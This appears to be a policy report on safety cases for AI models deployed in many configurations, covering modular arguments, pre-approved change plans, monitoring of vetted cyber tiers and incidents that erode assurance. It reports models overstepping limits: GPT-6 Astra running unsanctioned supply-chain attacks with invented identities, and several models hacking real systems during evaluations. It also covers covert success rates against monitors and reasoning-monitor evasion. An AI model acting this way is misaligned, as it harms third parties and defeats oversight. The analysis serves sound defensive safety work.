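Suppose a developer has four configurations with the same weights, and each needs 30 supporting claims. Twenty are the same for all four, and ten depend on the configuration. The developer could structure its safety case in three ways.

**A separate case for each configuration** contains 4 × 30 = 120 claims. Bate and Kelly, in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems*, describe this as the traditional approach in aerospace, and point out that a system engineers can rearrange would need a new case for every possible configuration. Cars now have the same problem. A keynote speaker at SPLC (2025), a conference on families of related software products, warned that wireless updates would greatly increase the number of configurations, partly because some owners don't install every update.

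Separate cases are easy to read, and writing each one gives the developer a chance to look for risks it missed before. But the cases tend to become inconsistent with each other. If the developer finds a mistake in a shared capability test, it has to correct four documents and may forget one.

**A common case with modules** contains 20 shared claims and 4 × 10 specific ones, or 60 in total, plus the links between them. *A Safety Case Approach to Assuring Configurable Architectures of Safety-Critical Product Lines* (Habli and Kelly, 2010) shows how this works for aircraft engine controllers that can use either of two types of sensor to measure the air entering the engine. With both types, the safety case needs the claim that the readings reach the controller safely. The partitioning of the engine's data network supports this claim for "smart" sensors, while redundant pipes support it for passive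 ones.

Habli and Kelly put an *argument contract* between the claim and its two possible supports. The main argument relies on the claim, and the contract records which module must guarantee it, so engineers can change the sensors without rewriting the main argument. Each choice has an "obligation" that ties it to the actual design, so nobody should use the network argument for an engine with passive sensors.

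The cyber example could have a contract for the claim that people planning an attack rarely get useful help. The classifier module would support that claim for the public, and the vetting module would support it for approved firms. But "rarely" is imprecise. In another of Habli and Kelly's examples, engineers can leave out an optional lock on the thrust reversers because the failure rate must be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour with or without the lock. AI developers have no comparable figure for most misuse claims, so two modules could satisfy the same contract and give very different amounts of protection.

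**A base case with a statement of changes** also starts with 60 claims, 30 in the base case and ten for each of the other three configurations. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid, provides a way to write the statements. It treats new rules, new evidence and design changes as challenges to the existing argument. The developer traces which claims a challenge damages, then decides how to repair them. For a relaxed variant, the developer would start at the classifier, mark all the evidence that used it, and follow the links up to the main claim. The damage can stop partway if a claim has enough other support.

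This structure takes the least work for one or two relaxed variants. But readers have to combine the documents themselves, which becomes difficult if the developer describes the fourth configuration as a change to the third, and the third as a change to the second. The method also misses any link that nobody wrote down.

Software can help keep a safety case up to date. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the research, found that companies still updated their cases by hand, which was expensive and led to errors. The tools researchers had proposed flagged more claims than a change affected. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues propose connecting claims to measurements, so that software can flag a claim for review when a measurement passes a set limit. They adapted the idea from self-driving cars and demonstrated it on a safety case template for cyber risk.

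The developer in the example could connect its vetting claim to the number of approved users. But it would have to choose its measurements carefully. If it tracked how many attacks the classifier detected, turning the classifier off would reduce that count to zero and make the configuration look safer.

| Structure | Main cost | Typical failure | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cases | Writing and correcting the same claims several times | The copies drift apart | Fine-tuned versions, which share few claims with the original |
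| Common case with modules | Careful design at the start, and staff who understand the links | A contract hides a dependency | Several long-lived variants with the same weights |
| Base case with a statement of changes | Tracing the effects of every change | The statement leaves out an effect, or the statements pile up | One or two relaxed variants |

### Anthropic's claim-by-claim update

Anthropic used the third structure when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its August 2026 Risk Report contains a long argument about misalignment, with eight numbered main claims. In the system card for the 5.1 pair, Anthropic keeps that argument and explains what the new model changes.

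| Claim in the August report | Update for the 5.1 model |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Some results are worse, but Anthropic judges the claim not significantly weaker |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Unchanged |
| 3.4 and 4.4, which rely on the alignment assessment | Somewhat weaker evidence, because staff had used the model less |
| 3 and 4, which 3.4 and 4.4 support | Little change in confidence, because each has other support |
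| 5 to 8 | No update needed |

The first update shows that a short entry can involve a lot of judgement. Covert capabilities are the skills a model would need to do something harmful without anyone noticing. On LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests of these skills, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic had also replaced the model that monitors for such behaviour with a stronger one. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection 22% of the time with thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings against the old monitor.

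Anthropic concludes that the new model isn't significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when it came out. This is reasonable with thinking on, but 22% is almost 50% higher than 15%. The comparison also makes the claim depend partly on a better monitor, which doesn't reduce the model's ability to act covertly. The conclusion may therefore not hold for customers whose traffic that monitor doesn't cover.

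The update is quite useful for someone who wants to know whether the new *model* raises the risk of misalignment. It is short, and Anthropic admits where the evidence has become weaker. It's much less useful for someone interested in one configuration:

- **A Fable 5.1 user** can't tell how fallback to Opus 4.8 affects the argument, because the update doesn't connect the audit's results on fallback to any claim.
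- **A vetted cyber customer** gets no claim-by-claim argument about misuse. The card's cyber chapter covers capability, the classifiers' coverage and their robustness. It has no section on whether vetting is an adequate replacement for them.

The update is also hard to read on its own. The system card quotes only the first two claims, so a reader has to find the others in a report that is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The same claim number can also refer to different claims in different reports. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, Claim 1 was about prior expectations and Claim 2 was about the alignment assessment. Anthropic could fix much of this by printing every claim in full and adding a column for each configuration.

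### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators face a similar problem with AI software that companies want to update often. In the United States, a company normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

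The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. **A description of the changes.** The company lists specific modifications, and states whether it will make them on all devices or differently at different sites.
2. **A protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
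3. **An impact assessment.** It compares the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

For example, the plan for software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans might let the company retrain it for two new makes of scanner and release the new version if it finds at least 95% of bleeds in a test set kept out of training. Adding tumour detection would change the device's intended use, so the company would need a new review.

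An AI developer could write a similar plan for its relaxed tier. It might allow itself to:

- approve up to 500 firms, as long as testers have tried to get a fake firm approved in the past six months and failed
- replace the classifier with one that catches at least as many attacks from a new test set
- move a firm from the strict to the intermediate classifier level, but only if the case already contains an argument for that level.

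New weights, powerful new tools and any loosening of the biology classifier would fall outside the plan. It helps to set these limits early, before a customer is pressing the developer for access. The FDA's requirement to consider changes together would also be useful. For example, approving more firms and loosening their classifiers might each be acceptable, but doing both would expose more people to a weaker safeguard.

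The medical imaging precedent doesn't fully carry over, because attackers adapt to avoid detection, unlike bleeds on a scan. A classifier that passes in May could fail in June after someone publishes a new jailbreak, so an AI plan needs an expiry date and a way to suspend it.

Retraining is a typical change in an FDA plan, but it's among the least suitable changes to include in a plan for a general-purpose model. Brain scan software has one job, so the company can test how well it does that job after retraining. Fine-tuning a general-purpose model for security work could weaken its refusals about biology, and no short list of pass marks would cover everything the fine-tuning might affect.

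Buhl and colleagues include something like a change plan in their sample safety case. It allows for a year of expected improvement from better scaffolds and prompts, and for further training using about 10% of the original pre-training compute. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case. This makes sense for capability but, like the European Commission's one-third threshold, could badly underestimate the effect of lost safeguards.

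The biggest difference is that an AI developer would usually approve its own plan, whereas the FDA can reject a vague one. Without an outside reviewer, the developer could at least publish the plan before using it, so that others can see whether the limits change later.

### Whether modules hide interactions

Critics could object that a modular case makes a system look simpler than it is. If one team writes the classifier module and another writes the monitoring module, neither may notice that the monitoring depends on the classifier's logs. Jaradat and Bate, in *Systematic Maintenance of Safety Cases to Reduce Risk*, warn that the parts of a safety case depend heavily on one another, and that a seemingly minor change can have a major effect. For example, removing the cyber classifier could affect bans, patching, prompt injection and the model's own behaviour.

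Contracts can deal with some of this if they state what each module depends on as well as what it guarantees. The monitoring module's contract would guarantee that monitoring detects an approved person preparing an attack, provided that a classifier logs every request. Turning the classifier off completely would then break a written condition. The developer should check such conditions against real traffic. According to The Next Web, contractor traffic bypassed Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026, so a condition that looked true in the design could have been false for most of a year.

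The developer can also make a grid with safeguards along one side and claims along the other, and mark each cell where the claim uses the safeguard's output. Habli and Kelly describe a similar grid that researchers made for a family of engine controllers, to trace which safety data could become unreliable when engineers moved from one product to another. In the two-configuration example, the developer would mark the cyber classifier against the claims about behaviour and prompt injection, even though the classifier's purpose is to stop misuse.

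But these methods only capture interactions that somebody has thought of. Habli and Kelly say that their approach isn't suitable for "novel and complex applications in poorly understood domains", which is a fair description of frontier AI. Before releasing its relaxed variant, this report's example developer would also need to test the whole configuration, with the remaining safeguards, tools and monitoring running together.

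The objection is therefore a good reason to limit what goes into shared modules. Capability results and the argument that the weights are secure are fairly safe to include, because they don't depend on which classifiers a customer has. Each set of safeguards should have a single, undivided misuse argument, written by people who can see every safeguard in the set. The invented developer would need three of these arguments, plus a claim about the total risk from all 12 live configurations, since an attacker who fails with one can try another.

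## Monitoring deployments with relaxed safeguards

A safety case for vetted users depends on the developer noticing when one of them is preparing an attack. Loosening a classifier makes this harder, because the classifier may have been both blocking requests and raising the alarms that investigators followed up. Identity checks, secure logins, usage limits and later review can partly make up for this. But they mostly can't stop a harmful answer in real time, and the newest models may need less than a day to complete an attack.

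### What the developer loses

When the classifier on a public version blocks a request for an exploit, a user who persists might rephrase the request, split it into parts or look for a jailbreak. Each attempt leaves an unusual record for investigators to examine. On a relaxed variant, the same user gets an answer to the first request. That request looks like a security firm's normal work, so the record may contain nothing suspicious.

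A developer that stops a classifier from blocking requests can still have it raise alarms. But if the developer removes a type of request from the classifier's coverage, it loses both the blocking and the alarms for those requests.

One advantage of silent alarms over blocks is that attackers can't see them, and so can't use them to work out what the classifier detects. Blocks do give attackers this feedback, and Anthropic's automated attacker uses it.

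### How Anthropic screens cyber requests

Anthropic screens for harmful cyber use in two stages. As with Opus 5, a probe checks all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second model, a trained classifier. Whether the traffic is blocked depends on both results. The probe presumably takes much less compute than the classifier, so Anthropic can run it on everything.

Anthropic trained these classifiers on examples of prohibited exchanges, then added imitation jailbreaks and attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

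The two-stage design works better for the general public than for security firms. Suppose 3% of the public's sessions involve cybersecurity, compared with 90% of the firms'. Out of 100,000 sessions from each group, the second model would examine about 3,000 from the public and 90,000 from the firms. For the firms, the probe would save hardly any work, and the second model would have to separate authorised attacks from criminal ones in almost every session.

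Anthropic also runs several generations of classifier at once. It tests each Claude model with that model's own safeguards to measure how many harmful examples the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught almost everything in the overall test. Sonnet 5's classifiers missed some prohibited requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Fable 5.1 blocked more harmless defensive coding than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but much less than Fable 5.

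An investigator can't compare alarm counts across models without knowing which classifier raised the alarms. If a customer moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5 and its alarms halve, its staff may have changed what they do, or the new model's classifier may just be less sensitive. The developer should store the classifier's version with every alarm. When it replaces a classifier, it should also run the old and new ones on the same traffic for a while, so it knows how big a change in alarms to expect.

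### Why one alarm threshold doesn't suit every tier

A classifier typically gives each session a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful sessions but also produces more false alarms. A threshold that works well for the public can be almost useless for vetted security firms, because so much of their legitimate work looks like an attack.

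The figures below are illustrative and don't come from any company. Each row has 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are harmful.

| Users and alarm | Harmful sessions detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, standard threshold | 95% | 1% | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Security firms, standard threshold | 95% | 20% | About 20,000 | 0.05% |
| Security firms, higher threshold | 60% | 2% | About 2,000 | 0.3% |
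| Security firms, alarm for contact with unapproved systems | 80% | 0.5% | About 500 | 1.6% |

In the first two rows, the classifier detects harm equally well, catching nine or ten of the harmful sessions in each. But investigators have to review about 106 alarms to find each harmful session among the public, and about 2,100 to find each one among the security firms. At ten minutes per alarm, reviewing all the alarms takes about 170 hours for the public and more than 3,300 for the security firms.

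Raising the threshold makes the workload manageable but misses four of the ten harmful sessions. Counting alarms for each customer doesn't help much either. If 500 customers have 200 sessions each, a normal customer produces about 40 false alarms, give or take about 6. If all ten harmful sessions came from one customer, its expected total would rise only to about 48, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

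The method in the last row works better because it uses different information. The developer asks each firm which systems it has permission to test, and raises an alarm when the model contacts any other system. A penetration tester and a criminal may need the same exploit, but they normally use it on different machines. The method would still miss an insider who falsely registers a victim's system, or anyone who copies the exploit and runs it elsewhere.

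The alarm threshold should also depend on what happens when an alarm is raised. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may have to review the flagged action, while a task running through the API stops. If one in five legitimate sessions stopped, a security firm would probably demand a looser classifier or switch to another provider. The developer can avoid this by setting two thresholds, a low one for recording an alarm and a much higher one for interrupting the user.

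OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter safeguards for accounts that the company considers higher risk. For these accounts, the model refuses most cyber requests that could serve either attackers or defenders, and the monitors look at more of the surrounding context.

### Controls that replace the block

A developer that stops blocking requests has several other controls, each with a different weakness:

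| Control | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Tell the developer who is responsible for an account | Show little about what that person will do later |
| Phishing-resistant login | Makes it harder to steal an account | Doesn't stop an approved user who turns against the rules |
| Limits on scope | Restrict access to certain systems or kinds of work | Depend on customers describing their work honestly |
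| Delayed review | Gives investigators time to connect separate sessions | May come after the damage |
| Audit logs | Show investigators what the user and the model did | Help only if someone keeps them for long enough |
| Withdrawal of access | Stops further requests | Can't take back an exploit that the model has already written |

In May 2026, OpenAI said that the safeguards on GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber would continue to block credential theft, stealth, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems, even for vetted defenders. This is sensible because few defenders need to do these things in normal work. Red teams sometimes do, when they have to imitate a real intruder.

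From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security, which protects against phishing (tricking someone into giving away their login). Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-on systems were phishing-resistant. This is convenient for a large firm, but OpenAI may be relying on the firm's own assurance. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI added stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse.

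OpenAI's threat model for Astra covers ways these controls can fail, including stolen trusted accounts, approved users who exceed their permitted scope, and people who spread a harmful project across several sessions, accounts or tools. OpenAI therefore assesses risk for whole operations and campaigns as well as for single requests. Because each step of a campaign can look harmless, delayed review is worth keeping even where real-time classifiers work well.

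OpenAI also expanded access to Astra in stages. The first organisations in its Daybreak programme had the full set of cyber safeguards, and looser ones were to follow as verification improved. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the company said it requires an extra security review before giving anyone wider cyber access, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

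Anthropic uses offline monitoring and investigation as well as real-time probes. Its Cyber Verification Program controls who gets looser cyber safeguards, but it's less clear what those users are still blocked from doing. Anthropic divides harmful cyber activity into prohibited uses and high-risk uses that could also be defensive. It says its classifiers cover the high-risk uses "at general access", which suggests that vetted users are still blocked from prohibited uses. But in the same document, Anthropic says its capability results with all safeguards off reflect what people with cyber access to Mythos 5.1 can use. A customer's access terms should state which blocks remain, because investigators need to know whether a successful request was permitted or got past a safeguard.

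#### How quickly someone has to respond

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network with strong defences. With safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but its median run took 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

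If real attacks took as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, a team that needed 24 hours to review an alarm would be too late at least half the time. The same team would be late much less often with GPT-6 Astra, so a developer that upgrades the model in a relaxed tier may have to respond faster, even if the customers and classifiers stay the same.

The test probably made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Automated software protected the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI didn't measure how much faster a skilled person could work with the model's help.

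The developer therefore needs someone on duty who can suspend an account within an hour or two of a high-risk alarm. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its internal use of Astra, where the monitoring system pages staff who can stop the work. The developer could reasonably suspend a vetted customer briefly on weaker evidence than a permanent ban requires, as long as the customer can reach a person who can restore access.

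#### When the records run out

Delayed review also depends on the developer still having the records. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days for most Mythos customers and not at all for some cyber customers. Suppose an attacker spends 20 days preparing and the victim reports the breach on day 45. Investigators could read only the last five days of preparation with 30-day retention, and none of it with zero retention.

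Zero retention makes sense for, say, a security firm, whose conversations may describe unpatched flaws in its clients' systems and would be valuable to thieves if stored. But it may also make use of the model hardest to investigate at the firms with the most sensitive work. OpenAI's May announcement doesn't give a retention period for its vetted users or mention audit logs.

A developer could keep less information for longer. For example, it could delete the conversation but keep a record of which account was used, the time, the classifier's score and the systems the model contacted. The customer could store the full logs and agree to hand them over in an investigation. Those logs would need protection against editing, because the person under investigation might work for the customer.

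### Attacks that nobody asked for

A cyber classifier that blocks misuse by users can also stop harmful actions that the model takes on its own. If the developer relaxes the classifier for a legitimate user, both protections may disappear. Checking the user's identity and requests won't reveal the model's own harmful actions, because the user may have done nothing wrong.

In September 2026, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues reported a test of this risk at AISI in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulation, with its cyber classifiers off. Each exercise specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed.

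GPT-6 Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software the target uses. It invented identities, contacted the volunteers who maintained an open-source project, and asked them to accept code without telling them what the code did. Other AI models simulated the volunteers and everything else in the test.

Astra tried to deliver the malicious code, the final stage of the attack, in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainers rejected. They might have been higher with more time, since some runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account.

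The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so 29.2% isn't an estimate for normal use. Astra also often suspected it was in a simulation and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the difference between the models. But Astra attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. In one case, it claimed that a 64-character code had 63 characters and must therefore be fake.

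Evidence also comes from outside simulations. AISI later disclosed that during one of its own cyber tests in July, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

OpenAI's own results seem to show the opposite. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings could be correct, because a model may behave better in everyday coding and worse when it is stuck on a hacking task. A vetted penetration tester's work is much closer to the hacking task, so flag rates from general use could badly underestimate the risk in a cyber tier with relaxed safeguards.

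In AISI's test, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing. When the researchers added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, this fell to 4 of 49. A developer could add that sentence to the system prompt of every configuration with relaxed safeguards, but 4 in 49 is still far too many to rely on the wording alone.

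Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs on these scenarios. The reply was always the same automatic message telling it to continue and use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs Astra treated this as approval. When a model asks to attack something, the scaffold should pause the task until a person answers and record the request as an alarm, instead of replying automatically. This works only for models that ask, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did.

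#### A separate monitor for the model

The developer can keep monitoring the model's behaviour even when it loosens the checks on users. For all external use of Astra that involves tools, OpenAI runs a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions in real time and intervenes if it detects severe misalignment. Since this monitor is separate from the cyber classifiers, OpenAI could leave it on for vetted customers without blocking the work they are allowed to do. To judge whether an action is unauthorised, though, the monitor needs information about what the customer has authorised, so it would help to give it the same list of approved systems as the alarms for misuse.

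But this monitor is probably not an adequate replacement for blocking. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* says that, under adversarial conditions, models like Astra could evade monitors that read their reasoning. Those conditions were mostly tests in which OpenAI told the models to try. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. It would be safer to block a few actions regardless of the model's reasoning, such as creating accounts on outside websites or publishing code to projects that the customer doesn't own.

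### Whether a small vetted group is easier to watch

Supporters of relaxed tiers can reasonably argue that a small group is easier to monitor than the public. If security firms ran 5,000 sessions with a 20% false-alarm rate, the developer would get about 1,000 false alarms, the same number as from 100,000 public sessions at 1%. The developer also knows whom to call about an alarm, can learn what each firm normally does, and can ask for proof that a client agreed to a test.

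Investigators who can review every alarm may still fail to recognise a harmful session. Only about 0.05% of the alarms from the security firms would be real, whatever the size of the tier. Investigators who see almost nothing but legitimate work for months may start closing alarms without reading them carefully. The developer could check for this by planting realistic harmful sessions and measuring how many its investigators catch.

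Vetted users, however, have the access that could do the most damage. AISI's results show how much more a model without safeguards might do for an attacker than such a model could a few months earlier. A few undetected sessions with relaxed safeguards could do more harm than everything that gets past the public classifier.

A rough calculation shows how the two views fit together. Suppose the public tier has 10 harmful sessions in 100,000 and the classifier blocks 95% of them, so 0.5 get through on average. If the relaxed tier has 5,000 sessions, the same rate of harmful use and no blocking, an average of 0.5 also get through there, even though the tier is a twentieth of the size. If vetting makes harmful use on the relaxed tier ten times rarer, that average falls to 0.05. But if each harmful session there does ten times as much damage as one on the public tier, the expected harm from the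 two tiers is equal again.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has published good estimates of how much vetting reduces harmful use or how much more damage relaxed access allows. Still, the calculation suggests that a small tier is safer only if vetting and fast response reduce harm by more than the extra access increases it. Small size helps with the response mainly because staff have time to investigate each alarm and call the customer.

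That advantage may not last, because OpenAI expects to broaden access as its verification and monitoring improve. If the relaxed tier grew from 5,000 sessions to 50,000, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to 10,000. Even if vetting made harmful use ten times rarer, as many harmful sessions would get through as in the public tier. The developer would therefore need better alarms before it let the tier grow that far.

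## How assurance erodes as configurations accumulate

A safety case describes a deployment as it was when the case was written. Developers keep changing prompts, classifiers and servers after that, so some of the evidence describes a configuration that no longer exists. Several public incidents from 2025 and 2026 show parts of this process. Most came from a mistake in one configuration, so they are weak evidence that having many configurations causes failures. The clearest sign that volume matters comes from Anthropic's training, where staff produced new tasks faster than they could review them.

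### How evidence goes out of date

| What goes wrong | Visible sign |
|---|---|
| The evidence is older than the live configuration | The last change to the prompt, classifier or weights came after the test date |
| A classifier update reaches some variants and not others | Variants that should share a classifier report different versions of it |
| An exception never expires | Nobody can give its end date, or the person who approved it has left |
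| Ownership is unclear | Two teams each think the other one checks the configuration |
| Tests use a setting that nobody uses | The settings in the test record match no live configuration |
| Someone misconfigures the system | The live setting differs from the written one |

Some of these problems become more likely as configurations accumulate. Suppose each classifier update has a 99% chance of reaching any one configuration correctly. With 12 live configurations, about 11% of updates will miss at least one of them, and with 24, about 21% will.

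The evidence also gets older as configurations accumulate. Suppose a developer has 900 hours of expert red-teaming a year and spends 74 hours on each set of safeguards, as Trajectory Labs did on Fable 5.1. It can retest three sets every three months, or six sets every six months. Going from three sets to six can therefore make the evidence twice as old, even if nobody makes a mistake.

### A safeguard that Anthropic replaced within two days

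When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards targeted people who might use the model to develop competing frontier models. If a classifier flagged a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answer less useful without telling the user. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, which lists changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations and light fine-tuning as possible methods. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Many users were angry about the secrecy, and within 48 hours the company announced that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead.

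Anthropic then had to revise the system card. According to the changelog added on 11 June, it rewrote its description of the safeguard and removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier version as "no longer relevant". It kept its findings about how the earlier safeguard might affect the model's welfare, but labelled them as applying to that version. Labelling seems better than removal, since anyone investigating a conversation from 10 June would want to know what Anthropic had found about the safeguard in use that day.

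In this case, the evidence became older than the live configuration, but the number of configurations didn't cause that. However, the change may have reached users at different times. Anthropic said that flagged API requests would return a reason for the refusal, but that customers using its automatic fallback would get this a few days later.

The same changelog lists a small error that does come from having two configurations. Charts in three sections used the name "Mythos" instead of "Fable". This probably did little harm, because the charts covered general capabilities, on which the two score similarly. On a cyber test, the same mistake could lead readers to credit the public version with abilities that its classifiers block.

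Fable 5 changed at least twice more, getting a new cyber classifier on 1 July and later a retrained biology classifier. For the biology update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and verified that it still generally caught harmful content while allowing more harmless work. This is a good way to make such a change, because it provides new evidence along with the new classifier. But after these changes, at least four configurations have had the name Fable 5, and a test result labelled only "Fable 5" could apply to any of them.

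The card also relies on several biology tests that Anthropic ran on an earlier helpful-only version of the model, which no customer uses. Anthropic expected that version and the final model to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities, but it discloses in a footnote that it never directly compared their performance.

### Faults on some servers and not others

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic served its models on three kinds of chip, through its own API and Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected these platforms very differently.

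One fault sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long inputs. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic began installing the fix on 4 September but didn't finish on Amazon's service until 18 September, so for two weeks customers of the same model could have had either the faulty or the corrected version.

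The other two faults affected how the model chose its next word on Google's chips. One of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Neither affected the Amazon or Google cloud services.

These cases involved misconfiguration and an update that reached platforms at different times. Having many configurations contributed to the problems. Anthropic couldn't have sent requests to the wrong group of servers if it had had only one, and the different symptoms on each platform made the problem look random. The faults in choosing words could have happened on a single platform, but they would probably have been easier to diagnose there.

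The post-mortem is about the quality of answers and doesn't report any safety failures, but a similar fault could affect safety, and an average might hide it. Suppose a model normally gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of harmful requests, but to 5% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall rate rises only to 0.14%. If 16% do, it rises to 0.88%. Some users would get harmful answers much more often than either average suggests, because Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

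Anthropic's usual checks didn't catch the faults. The company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to a small group first, but Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes well enough to pass. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers use.

### Grok's system prompts

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for problems around the clock.

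Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI said an update to other software had reactivated retired instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model, which suggests that tests of the model with a different prompt might have found nothing wrong.

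The May incident is closest to unclear ownership, since one person could change a public product without approval from anyone responsible for it. The July incident is a case of old instructions that nobody had fully removed. Neither shows an effect of having many variants, because one bad prompt was enough to cause each incident. Both explanations come from xAI, and outsiders can't easily check them.

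The measures xAI announced in May might not have prevented the July incident even if xAI had fully implemented them. A rule about editing the prompt doesn't necessarily cover other software that adds text to it. A developer therefore needs to check the complete text that reaches the model as well as the approved prompt file.

### Test environments with an open internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber evaluations. The evaluation company Irregular had supplied the test environments. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about it until Anthropic reviewed its records, according to Anthropic.

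In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, attacked the real website and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

After a Meta model exploited a flaw in another company's service during testing, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

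This was a simple misconfiguration, and it continued because responsibility for it was unclear. Anthropic and Irregular could each have tested the connection, but evidently neither made sure that anyone did.

It is hard to say how much the number of configurations contributed to the incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios. The accounts may differ because Irregular's concentrates on the scenario with the real website's name. In that scenario, one faulty environment affected several companies' models because the companies shared a configuration. Merging variants risks spreading faults in the same way.

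The volume of testing probably made the fault harder to notice. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations across several models in 48–72 hours, and it says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. A fourth incident, from January, didn't come to light until August, after Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

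It would have been far easier to check the setting directly, by trying to open an outside website from inside the environment before the first run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network configuration before every evaluation of its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards.

### Whether the number of configurations is to blame

The best evidence that assurance erodes as configurations accumulate comes from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, the automatically scored tasks it uses to train models. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each one that the automated checks flagged, and the backlog grew. The company also found that misconfigurations had exposed the model's private reasoning in some training runs, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

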